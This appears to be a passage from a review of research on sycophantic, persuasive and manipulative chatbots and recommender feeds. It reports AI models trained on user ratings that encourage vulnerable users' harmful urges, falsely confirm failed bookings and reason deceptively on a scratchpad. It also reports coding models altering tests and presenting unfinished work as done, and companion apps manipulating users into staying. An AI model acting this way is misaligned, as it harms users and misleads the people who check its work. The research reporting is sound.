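Using paid raters offers one protection. The model normally has no information about the person who will judge its reply, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. But a user who clicks a thumbs-up button has usually just told the model a good deal about themselves. Companies still have reasons to train on these clicks, which cost nothing to collect and track what customers enjoy.

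Williams and colleagues tested what such training might produce. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, and had it talk to users played by another language model, which also rated the replies. In each round, they treated the best-rated conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated as thumbs down, then trained the model on them. The experiment used four kinds of conversation, with 128,000 different openings in total.

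| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as violence, theft or drug use | To encourage the urge, sometimes with tips for acting on it |
| Booking assistance | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed, which the user could not see | To claim that the booking had gone through, carry on as if nothing had happened, or put the user off the trip |
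| Action advice | Being there when the user tried something harmful for the first time and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on. The original model already flattered users about politics and gave some bad advice about risky actions. But it hardly ever encouraged a user to take drugs, so the new training had to overcome its earlier safety training, and did so quickly. Larger models from another family, Google's Gemma 2, developed the same problems.

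### Two users in a hundred

Not everyone in a therapy-like conversation wants encouragement to do harm, so Williams and colleagues repeated that part of the experiment with two groups of simulated users. Most gave good ratings to sound advice. The others, whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, gave good ratings when it supported their harmful urges.

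Even when only 2 per cent of users belonged to the vulnerable group, the model learned to recognise them, and it encouraged their urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one example, the trained model responded in opposite ways to two users who differed only in their described character. The effect also appeared when the descriptions contained other differences between the groups, so it did not depend on the word "gullible" or anything like it.

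The reward explains why the behaviour split in two. A model that encouraged everybody would please only 2 users in 100, and one that gave everyone sound advice would please only the other 98. To get a good rating from all 100, a model has to tell the two groups apart. Training produced this very close fit between output and user. To match it, ELIZA's script would have needed a hand-written rule for gullible people.

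### Remedies that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. This helped little, even when safety examples made up 75 per cent of the training data.

They then had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one with written principles, one with a five-point scale of harm, and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter caught most of the blatant cases, but the model being trained still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that got through.

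In the booking conversations, the filter backfired. The model stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to put users off booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This was another way to avoid bad ratings, and one that is harder to object to. Customers who are talked out of a trip may never suspect anything, whereas those told a false story about a booking find out when they arrive at the airport without a ticket.

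Standard tests largely failed to detect the change. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. The model that targeted 2 per cent of users showed no difference, presumably because nothing in the benchmark questions suggested that the person asking was vulnerable. Safety training improved the scores without removing the harmful behaviour, so a company that relied on the benchmarks might wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

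### What the scratchpad can prove

The researchers also gave a model trained with 10 per cent vulnerable users a private scratchpad, where it wrote out its reasoning before replying. They compared its notes on the same user when that user was given each of the two kinds of character. In the notes, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. Quite often it also proposed to manipulate or deceive the user for the user's benefit. It rarely wrote down an openly harmful motive.

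Williams and colleagues decline to conclude that the model acted with intention, although its scratchpad reasoning looks like evidence of it. Earlier research had found that what a model writes on a scratchpad may not reflect the process that produces its reply, and the scratchpad played no part in this model's training. The researchers think training on reward may have distorted the model's reasoning until it justified whatever had scored well.

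The false booking confirmations are a better candidate for deception in the intent sense, because the model produced them after receiving the error message. Even so, the experiment shows only that training made a false statement more likely in that situation. That is enough under the effect-based definitions of deception, since the false confirmations appeared regularly and persisted because training rewarded them.

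### How far simulated users can stand in for people

Williams and colleagues used simulated users, partly because it would be unethical to reward a chatbot for encouraging a real person's drug habit. In most of the experiments, the small Llama model they were training also played the user. Some of the behavior that training produced may therefore exploit quirks in Llama's ratings rather than weaknesses that people share. The researchers also acknowledge that the action-advice set-up is unrealistic, since it assumes that harmful choices always have pleasant results at first.

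Their main reply is that the targeting result requires very little realism from the simulation. If even a small minority of real users reward harmful replies, a model could learn in training to identify those users. This is persuasive up to a point, but the simulated minority gave consistent ratings and left recognisable clues in every conversation. Real people rate few replies and do so for many different reasons. Some of the most vulnerable may never rate any.

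Some evidence comes from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which training on human feedback made language models better at convincing human raters that wrong answers to factual and programming questions were right. The stakes were much lower than in therapy, but the models also had no prior information about the raters, which should have made them harder to exploit than users. The problem has also occurred outside laboratories. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the chatbot too flattering.

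The simulations leave open whether chatbots could learn the slower kind of manipulation that Russell describes. Williams and colleagues tried rewarding the model over as many as ten steps, but training became unstable, and the model did not become much more harmful than it did with one or two. They predict that better training methods will change this.

### Training for warmth

A company may also want its chatbot to sound kinder without wanting it to agree with users more. According to Shi and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues tested what else changes when models are trained to be warmer and more empathetic. The warmer models made more mistakes and were more sycophantic, meaning they were more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. The effect was strongest when users expressed vulnerability.

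This is an important difference between learned and scripted sympathy. Weizenbaum could have added twenty consoling sentences to ELIZA's script without altering the rules for any other keyword. In a language model, the same learned numbers produce both the tone and the facts, so training that adjusts one can disturb the other. Perhaps the warm replies a model learns from seldom contradict anybody, and it learns to agree as well as to sound warm. The people who chose warmth as the goal may not have intended this or known about it. The experiment measured only the models' answers, so it doesn't show whether anyone believed them.

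### Deception without anyone's approval at stake

Training can also produce deception when users don't rate the system's replies. A system rewarded for completing tasks might do well by claiming to have completed them. Coding models are a well-documented example. A model rewarded when its program passes a set of tests may learn to alter the tests, or to write code that returns the expected answers without solving the problem, and then present the work as finished. Deceptive replies therefore don't all come from flattery, and a company that stopped training on users' ratings would still have to check whether its model reports its own work accurately.

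## Experiments on people who talk to agreeable or persuasive chatbots

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how agreement from chatbots affects people seeking personal advice, mainly about quarrels. They first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. Then they gave 2,405 people in the United States either flattering or critical replies and compared how the two groups judged their own behaviour.

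### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues sent three kinds of message to 11 language models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. About 3,000 were ordinary requests for advice. Another 2,000 came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who behaved badly, and in every case the readers had voted against the writer. The remaining 6,560 described harmful or dishonest plans, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. A separate language model, which the researchers had checked against human raters, judged whether each reply explicitly approved of what the user had done or wanted to do.

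On average, the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This is apparently a difference in percentage points, because people's approval rate for the Reddit posts was 0 per cent, and a percentage increase from 0 is undefined. If so, the models approved in about 87 per cent of ordinary requests for advice, compared with 39 per cent for people. The models approved in 51 per cent of the Reddit disputes and 47 per cent of the harmful plans.

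The last figure is easy to misread because the rates leave out replies that neither approve nor disapprove. A typical model gave an explicit verdict on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful plans and approved 47 per cent of those, or roughly one in ten of all the plans. That is still too many, given that the plans include forgery. The rate for people is 0 per cent because the researchers chose posts that readers had condemned. Newer models have replaced most of the ones they tested.

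### Imagined quarrels and real ones

The experiments had two designs. In the first, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. Each person read a single reply, which either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the readers who had condemned it. They then wrote a message to the other party and rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair matters, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour.

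In the second design, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that was set up either to affirm them or not to. The affirming version approved of users about as often as leading commercial models did. The researchers steered people towards ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts, according to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

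The table gives the difference that flattery made, compared with criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, reply in a warm or a machine-like style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as from a person or from an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In the live chats, this means people felt about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to make amends. These ratings measure intentions, and the study did not check whether participants later apologised. Their messages to the other party are closer to behaviour. In these messages, 75 per cent of people apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50 per cent after a flattering one.

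Neither a warm style nor the label had a significant effect on either judgement. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced them just as much. The earlier experiment with warning labels had a similar result.

Nobody in these experiments received a neutral reply. The researchers had tried some, but people often read them as mild approval. The experiments therefore compare flattering replies with ones that Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes as critical but polite. Some of the difference may come from criticism making people humbler, but the experiments can't show how much. It is also unclear who was at fault in the live chats. A person who had done nothing wrong might be better off hearing so, and would be right not to apologise.

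The flattering replies may have had this effect partly because they were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A user who hears only about her own feelings for eight turns has less reason to think about her sister's.

### Why people liked the flatterer

People rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality, trusted the flattering model more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people value thinking well of themselves, so they return to whatever lets them do it. The researchers did not test this explanation, and each participant saw only one kind of reply, so nobody had to choose between the two.

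People often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and the flattery affected them more when they considered the model more objective. This may be because a friend who takes your side could just be loyal, whereas agreement from a source that seems impartial feels like confirmation that you are right.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report experiments with 3,285 participants across four political topics and four language models. Given a choice, participants consistently preferred a chatbot that agreed with them to one that challenged them. A brief conversation with an agreeable chatbot made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a conversation with a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. The agreeable chatbots also raised people's opinion of themselves on traits such as intelligence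 and empathy. Participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

The experiments separated two parts of sycophancy that usually occur together. A one-sided selection of facts accounted for the change in people's attitudes, and validation accounted for their enjoyment. If that is right, a chatbot that praises users but presents both sides of the evidence should be popular and do little harm to their opinions, while a cold chatbot that gives only convenient facts should be less enjoyable and do more harm. The paper was still an unreviewed preprint when PsyPost covered it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, so this explanation needs confirmation.

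### Friendly chatbots and agreeable ones

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied agreement and tone independently. They had 224 people each discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots built on GPT-4o. The chatbots all had the same information about the subject. Two spoke warmly and two neutrally. In each pair, one gradually shifted towards the user's opinion and the other stayed balanced.

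Agreeing with users made a warm chatbot seem less authentic than staying balanced did (3.55 against 4.03 on a 7-point scale), but it made a neutral chatbot seem more authentic (4.09 against 3.71). People trusted a chatbot more when it seemed authentic. One user compared the warm, agreeable version to a "yes man", but others took agreement as a sign that they had argued well. A 26-year-old man whose chatbot had been programmed to agree with him doubted this, because he thought he had made good points about the future of driverless cars.

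In Sun and Wang's experiment, neither the chatbot's tone nor its agreement significantly changed people's opinions of self-driving cars. This seems to conflict with Rathje and colleagues' result, but the agreeable chatbots may have given people too little information to change their opinions. One woman complained that the chatbot agreed with everything she said without adding much information for or against it. The sample was also small, and the difference between the chatbots was subtle. When asked how far the chatbot had adapted to their views, people rated the agreeable ones 4.58 out of 7 on average and the balanced ones 4.01.

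### One-sided questions to a search chatbot

*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) was an early experiment on whether a chatbot might be an echo chamber. Its 115 participants researched a controversial topic, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, and wrote a short essay. Some used a keyword search page. Others used a chatbot built on a version of GPT-4 that summarised what it found, with or without links to its sources. All the systems drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents.

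The search page used a classical algorithm that matches words by how they sound, which makes this one of the few chatbot experiments with a simple program for comparison. Among search users, the share of questions slanted towards their own view exceeded the share slanted against it by about 1 percentage point. Among chatbot users, the difference was 15 or 16 points. Since people asked only three or four questions each, the chatbot difference amounts to roughly one extra slanted question for every two people.

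After the search, chatbot users also showed a wider gap between how much they agreed with an article on their own side and with one on the other. But their stated opinions hadn't changed, and their essays were no more one-sided than those of people who used the search page.

The slanted questions may have come from the chat format rather than the language model. People type fragments with no opinion in them, such as "sanctuary cities funding", into a search box, but they write whole sentences to a chatbot. One participant's question began by calling American college disgustingly overpriced and greedy. A keyword program with the same chat window might have drawn out the same complaints.

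In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave the chatbot an opinion by changing its instructions and the documents it searched. When it leaned towards the user's view, the excess of slanted questions was 43 points, compared with 16 for the neutral chatbot. Opinions moved by about a quarter of a point on a 6-point scale, which fell just short of statistical significance. People did not rate this chatbot as significantly more biased than the neutral one. A chatbot that leaned against the user made essays more balanced but hardly changed the questions people asked. The neutral group came from the first experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign people across all three groups.

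Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly, and later research on related questions is mixed. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies in which people's beliefs influenced their search terms and narrow search algorithms then limited how far those beliefs changed. The pattern appeared on platforms from Google to AI-assisted search, so it does not depend on a chatbot. *No Evidence for Selective Exposure in Search Query Formulations* (Bruns, 2025) summarises a conference talk by Victoria Vziatysheva, who reported a contrary result about how people phrase their searches.

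### An echo chamber with one member

A chatbot can echo a view that nobody else holds. Suppose a man believes that his neighbour's hedge is giving him headaches. A feed that selects posts to please him will soon run out of other people's posts about it and may have to show him loosely related ones, such as gardening tips. A chatbot can write him five paragraphs on pollen, mould and inconsiderate neighbours, then five more when he asks about his insomnia.

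The chatbot also needs much less information about him. A recommender has to collect clicks before it can predict what he likes, but he tells the chatbot in his first message. Other people can see a post, and one of them may reply that hedges don't do that, but nobody else sees a private conversation.

Most of what a sycophantic chatbot writes could still be true. Batista and Griffiths therefore distinguish sycophancy from making things up, and treat it as a bias in which data the user sees. Like a feed, the chatbot selects what to show the user, but it selects from everything it is able to write. In their number-guessing experiment, people who used an unmodified GPT model grew more confident over three rounds, by about 5 points on average, although few of them found the rule.

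Chatbots can adjust political answers in the same way. *AI Pandering* reports that ChatGPT gave different accounts of politics to users with different views, most strongly when those views were extreme, and sometimes encouraged them to act on their beliefs. The users were simulated personas, so the study offers evidence that ChatGPT fits its answers to users' views but did not measure how those answers affect readers.

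The experiments do not show whether echo chambers are stronger in feeds or in chats. Ludwig and colleagues' news experiment, for example, used different topics and measurements from the chatbot experiments. A fair comparison would give people the same one-sided facts, either as posts in a feed or as replies in a chat.

### Model size, training and personal details

If a one-sided choice of facts moves opinions, a more capable model might move them further. Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, has tested this with models that argue for a position the researchers chose, rather than echoing the user. In an experiment published in 2025, he and colleagues had 24 language models of very different sizes write single messages on political issues, which about 26,000 Americans read. Persuasiveness rose with model size at first and then flattened. The largest models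 were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth as large, and most of the early gain came from larger models' ability to write a coherent message that stayed on the subject.

In a second set of experiments that year, about 77,000 people in Britain held conversations with 19 models. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added roughly the same amount, somewhat under 2 percentage points, to the average change in opinion. At that rate, doubling the computing power adds about half a point, and each further point requires many times more computing power than the last.

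Further training aimed at persuasion mattered more, raising the effect by up to 51 per cent. Changing the instructions raised it by up to 27 per cent, and the most effective instruction was to rely on facts and evidence. Giving the model personal details about the user added well under one point on average. Tailoring to the user made Williams and colleagues' trained model dangerous to a few simulated users, but it did little to make political arguments more persuasive to the general public. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

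### Debaters, canvassers and the number of claims

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with several groups of human persuaders, including people who persuade for a living. Members of the public in Britain rated a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI had the instruction that had worked best in the earlier research.

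The table shows the average shift towards the persuader's side, compared with a chat about something non-political.

| Persuader | Background or preparation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | Roughly the best tenth of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Eight hours of paid research, on issues they chose | 8.3 |
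| The same debaters, coached | Eight more hours, studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI | An instruction to provide information | about 12.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the best persuaders could win up to £1,000. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments was reliably more persuasive than the AI. Among members of the public who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

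Speed seems to explain much of the AI's lead. The AI sent 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Slowing it down also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation.

Across all the groups, persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims. Cutting the claims to a third reduced the AI's persuasive effect by about 4 points, so each doubling corresponds to a gain of roughly 2.6 points. Accuracy made little difference. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

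The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Coached debaters made only 4 to 5 claims per conversation, up from about 3 without coaching, yet they matched an AI that made 12. Either each of their claims was more persuasive, or they had other strengths that made up for having fewer. The researchers also changed the length and speed of the AI's replies together and did not vary the number of claims separately, so some of the difference may come from readers having more time to think of objections.

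In a final experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. The experiment measured actual donations, but the sums were small, and the canvassers had to type when they may be more persuasive in person.

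Most of the change in opinion did not last. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect among people who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to give. The effect of a single conversation does not reliably predict the effect of consulting a chatbot every day, because repetition might renew the effect or people might get tired of the conversations.

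### Dialogues that weaken a belief

The same ability can work against an echo chamber. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, about 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. They then had a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to talk them out of the belief. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. The chatbot could respond to the particular evidence each person had given, which a general leaflet can't do.

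Nothing built into a chatbot steers such conversations toward the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. The outcome depends on the instructions a person writes for the chatbot.

People would also have to choose a chatbot that argues with them, but Rathje and colleagues' participants preferred one that agreed. In Costello's experiment, the researchers made that choice for the participants. A company that lets customers choose their chatbot, or trains it on their ratings, can expect customers to favour agreement.

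### What a script could have done

Only Sharma and colleagues' search page included a simple program, though some of the other experiments came close to testing one by accident. In Cheng and colleagues' first design, people imagined a quarrel and read a fixed reply prepared by the researchers, which a few lines of code could have displayed. Flattery had a larger effect in this design than in the live chats, though people's judgments about an imaginary quarrel are probably easier to influence than their judgments about their own. Decades earlier, Fogg and Nass had found that scripted praise raised people's opinion of their own work.

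A scripted chatbot like ELIZA would have failed with the 800 people who discussed their own quarrels. If someone typed "I shouted at my sister at her wedding", ELIZA could ask about the family, but it could not write that the sister had provoked the shouting or give reasons why it was understandable. A programmer could add a rule to approve of whatever the user reports, but the chatbot would then also approve of things the user was confessing to, and people might notice fairly soon.

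The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give a rough measure of what conversation adds to political persuasion. The researchers also had some people read a fixed message of about 200 words written by the AI. Conversations changed opinions 40 to 50 per cent more than the message did, so the message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. Any program that can display text could have delivered the message.

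## Audits and logs of services in use

Researchers built or altered most of the feeds and chatbots in the experiments described so far. To study a service as it normally runs, they can read its logs, which record what customers did. They can also *audit* it by using it themselves, often through automated accounts, and recording what it sends back.

### Film ratings on MovieLens

MovieLens is a website that recommends films by collaborative filtering. GroupLens, the University of Minnesota research group that runs it, can follow members' ratings over time. In *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014), Nguyen, Hui and colleagues used these records to test Pariser's claim that recommenders trap people in increasingly similar content.

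Nguyen (2014) explains the method in a summary on the group's website. The researchers discarded each member's first 15 ratings, because MovieLens had picked those films to learn a newcomer's tastes. They also discarded ratings from the next three months, since new members often rate films they saw before joining. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten. Members who had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks formed one group, and members who had never taken any formed the other. The researchers judged how similar two films were by comparing descriptive tags, because ratings show who liked a film but not what it contains.

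MovieLens recommended a slightly narrower range of films as members rated more of them, and the films that members watched (or at least rated) also became more alike. But this narrowing was smaller among members who took recommendations than among those who ignored them. Members who took recommendations also gave their films higher ratings.

*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) offers an explanation of how viewing can narrow without a recommender. If a woman enjoys a Danish crime film, she learns that she would probably enjoy others, and she is surer about them than about musicals. If she dislikes taking chances, she picks another Danish crime film, and her viewing narrows. A recommendation gives her information about a film she knows nothing about, which makes choosing it less risky. In this model, more varied viewing does not always leave people better off.

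Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020), in *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, also used MovieLens data. They simulated prolonged exposure to collaborative filtering and found that it substantially reduced variety. Once a simulated user was in a narrow range of films, changing that user's own ratings did little to widen it. These results are more pessimistic than those from the logs, but the two conflict less than they seem to, because a programmer decides how simulated users respond to recommendations, whereas MovieLens members could ignore the list or hear about a film from a friend.

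### Clicks that would have happened anyway

MovieLens members chose for themselves whether to follow recommendations. Nguyen and colleagues compared how varied the two groups' films were at both the start and the end, but the members who followed recommendations might have kept broad tastes anyway. The logs are therefore good evidence that a simple recommender need not narrow its users' tastes much, but weaker evidence that it widens them.

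The same difficulty affects attempts to measure a recommender's influence by counting clicks. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) describes a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended winter hat. Counts of such clicks suggest that recommenders produce 10 to 30 per cent of a site's activity. But someone buying winter gloves might well have searched for a hat anyway, so these figures probably overstate the effect, perhaps by a lot. Measuring the effect requires knowing what the shopper would have done without the recommender, which logs don't record.

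### Counterfactual bots on YouTube

An audit with automated accounts avoids part of this problem because the researchers decide what each account does. They have each new account watch a prepared set of videos, which gives it a viewing history that reflects particular tastes, and then record the recommendations it receives. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* describes an audit with 360 such accounts, 60 for each of six political groups from far left to far right. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube and problematic content, found that most earlier studies ignored personalisation and simply followed recommendations from a starting video.

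If an account that watches far-right videos gets more far-right videos, the audit doesn't show whether YouTube made matters worse, because a real person with the same tastes might have found even more extreme material by searching for it. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) designed an audit to make that comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They had browsing records from a panel of 87,988 Americans and chose 125 viewing histories, most of them from people who watched a lot of far-right videos.

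For each history, four bots logged in to separate accounts and watched the first 60 videos that the real person had watched. YouTube therefore had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The second always took the top recommendation in the sidebar, the third picked at random from the sidebar, and the fourth picked at random from the homepage. Hosseinmardi and colleagues scored each video's political leaning by its channel and calculated

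user's part = partisanship of the person's own videos − partisanship of the recommended videos.

Suppose, with invented scores, that a man's own videos average 0.15 on the right-wing side of the scale, and the bot that follows the sidebar averages 0.06. Researchers who measured only the bot might conclude that YouTube was pushing him to the right. Comparing the two scores shows that his viewing would have been more moderate if he had followed the sidebar.

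Hosseinmardi and colleagues found this pattern on average for all three rules. The gap was small for people who watched centrist news, but it grew with the number of far-right videos in the first 60. Their estimates for the sidebar imply that 30 such videos widen the gap by about one standard deviation of the partisanship scale. Earlier research had shown that people who watch several highly partisan videos close together go on to watch more of them. In this study, the bots that followed recommendations after such a burst watched less partisan material than the real people did, so the increase seems to have come from the viewers.

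The researchers also tested how quickly YouTube adjusts when someone's tastes change. After watching 30 far-right videos, a bot switched to videos from a moderate person's history. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos, but a few remained on the homepage even after 90. Starting with 120 far-right videos instead of 30 slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar. By contrast, the click-counting feed in the earlier model takes as long to undo a drift as it took to build one. If a reader's tastes reversed after 20 rounds, the feed would need another 20 to return to equal shares.

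These results fit the weak effects Liu and colleagues found when they slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube. However, the results apply only to YouTube in early 2023. YouTube had changed its recommender in 2019 and claimed that this cut the time people spent watching borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70 per cent. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

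A more basic objection is that the panel members' choices may not have been entirely their own. They had used YouTube before, and its recommendations may have helped to form the tastes that the bots copied. They may also have clicked on recommendations during the 60 videos that the study attributes to their preferences. The experiment shows fairly convincingly what would happen if these people let YouTube choose for them today, but it can't show what they would like now if YouTube had never recommended anything to them.

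### TikTok before the 2024 election

TikTok users mostly watch what the "For You" feed shows them, rather than videos they find through searches or subscriptions. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, audited this feed for 27 weeks before the election. Each week they set up new accounts on 21 phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos favourable to one party, then six days watching the feed. Of the 567 runs attempted, 323 succeeded.

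Both kinds of partisan account got more political videos that matched their training than the untrained accounts did. The initial surge of political videos faded during the week but stayed above the level of the untrained accounts. The feeds narrowed somewhat, but they did not drift steadily towards 98 per cent. Later accounts received more one-sided feeds than earlier ones as the election approached, but the researchers started with new accounts each week, so this trend cannot be a single account's feed becoming more one-sided over time.

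Republican accounts received about 11.5 per cent more content favourable to their side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts saw about 7.5 per cent more from the opposing side. Most of this difference came from videos attacking the account's own party. Anti-Democratic videos reached Democratic accounts at a rate of 14.2 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent for anti-Republican videos on Republican accounts. Democratic accounts' feeds were therefore less of an echo chamber by the usual measure, but viewers may not gain much from opposing content that consists mainly of attacks on their side.

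Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether popularity could explain the difference. They built 48 models that recommended videos based only on visible numbers such as likes, comments, plays and followers. The real feed was considerably more skewed towards Republicans than these models predicted. This is some evidence that simple counts like these would not have produced the same feed, though TikTok also has data that outsiders can't see, such as how long people watch.

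The audit did not establish the cause. The supply of videos may have differed, or the accounts' training may have differed in more than party, since 8 of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to office holders and the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators. The researchers could classify only videos with English transcripts, about a quarter of those recommended. They did not measure whether anyone's opinions changed.

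### Why the method predicts the finding

Of the 129 studies that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 76 supported the echo chamber hypothesis, 27 had mixed results and 26 found little or no support. They note that researchers may find it harder to publish negative results, and the studies mostly measured different things, so these counts do not mean the odds are about three to one in favour of the hypothesis.

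Data-driven methods account for 85 of the studies. Typically, researchers download records from a platform, draw a network linking people who have interacted, and use a program to look for clusters. If the clusters are separate enough, the researchers conclude that there are echo chambers. This approach defines an echo chamber by *homophily*. Other researchers define it by exposure, the range of content that reaches a person. Surveys usually cover all the news a person consumes.

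Suppose a woman reposts 20 messages in a month, all from her own party. Her feed also contains many posts from the other party, which she reads with irritation, and she watches the evening news. A study of repost networks would place her deep inside an echo chamber, a log of her feed would show a fairly mixed range of posts, and a survey of her media habits would show no echo chamber at all. All three studies could be accurate. Reposting usually signals approval, so a map of reposts will look more divided than a map of what people read.

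One study in the review found that on the Chinese network Weibo, reposting promoted polarisation while commenting encouraged consensus. Network studies tend to find that the most active users are the most enclosed, but surveys find that politically engaged people are less at risk, probably because they also use more sources. The choice of platform also matters. Most studies in the review used Twitter or Facebook, which had made data available to researchers, and only seven used data-driven methods to compare platforms.

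Audits of the same platform can also disagree. Hartmann and colleagues cite an audit by Whittaker and colleagues that found that YouTube's recommendations amplified extreme content, while Reddit's and Gab's did not. Whittaker's team used automated accounts to see what the recommender would offer. Hosseinmardi's team later compared what the recommender offered with what real viewers chose, and reached a much more favorable conclusion about YouTube.

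### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Audits of simulated feeling are rarer. A well-known one, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), tested what companion apps do when a user wants to leave. The researchers collected 200 responses to goodbyes from each of six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o played the user, although the paper's abstract describes the 1,200 goodbyes as "real farewells". The model chatted for four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a prepared message such as "I think I'll log off now".

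Two people checked every reply for emotional manipulation. They found it in 59 per cent of PolyBuzz's replies, 57 per cent of Talkie's, 31 per cent of Replika's, 26.5 per cent of Character.ai's and 13.5 per cent of Chai's. Flourish, a wellness app, had none. The paper's headline average of 37 per cent excludes Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31 per cent.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested most of the tactics on people. After a 15-minute chat with a companion built on GPT-4, 1,161 participants had to send a goodbye message. The program replied with one fixed sentence, which was either a plain goodbye or one of five tactics. Participants could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

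| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent afterwards in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 |
| Suggests that leaving will hurt the companion | 21% | 0.93 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 1.46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 |
| Holds the user back, for example by "grabbing" an arm | 13% | 1.59 |
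| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | Not tested |
| Plain goodbye | – | 0.23 |

(The shares add up to more than 100 per cent, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.)

The most effective sentence was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." It kept people in the chat for an average of 98 seconds, compared with 16 after a plain goodbye. The paper correctly describes the increase in messages as up to fourteenfold, but this amounted to only three or four short messages.

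Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Among 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, and one offered to return "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

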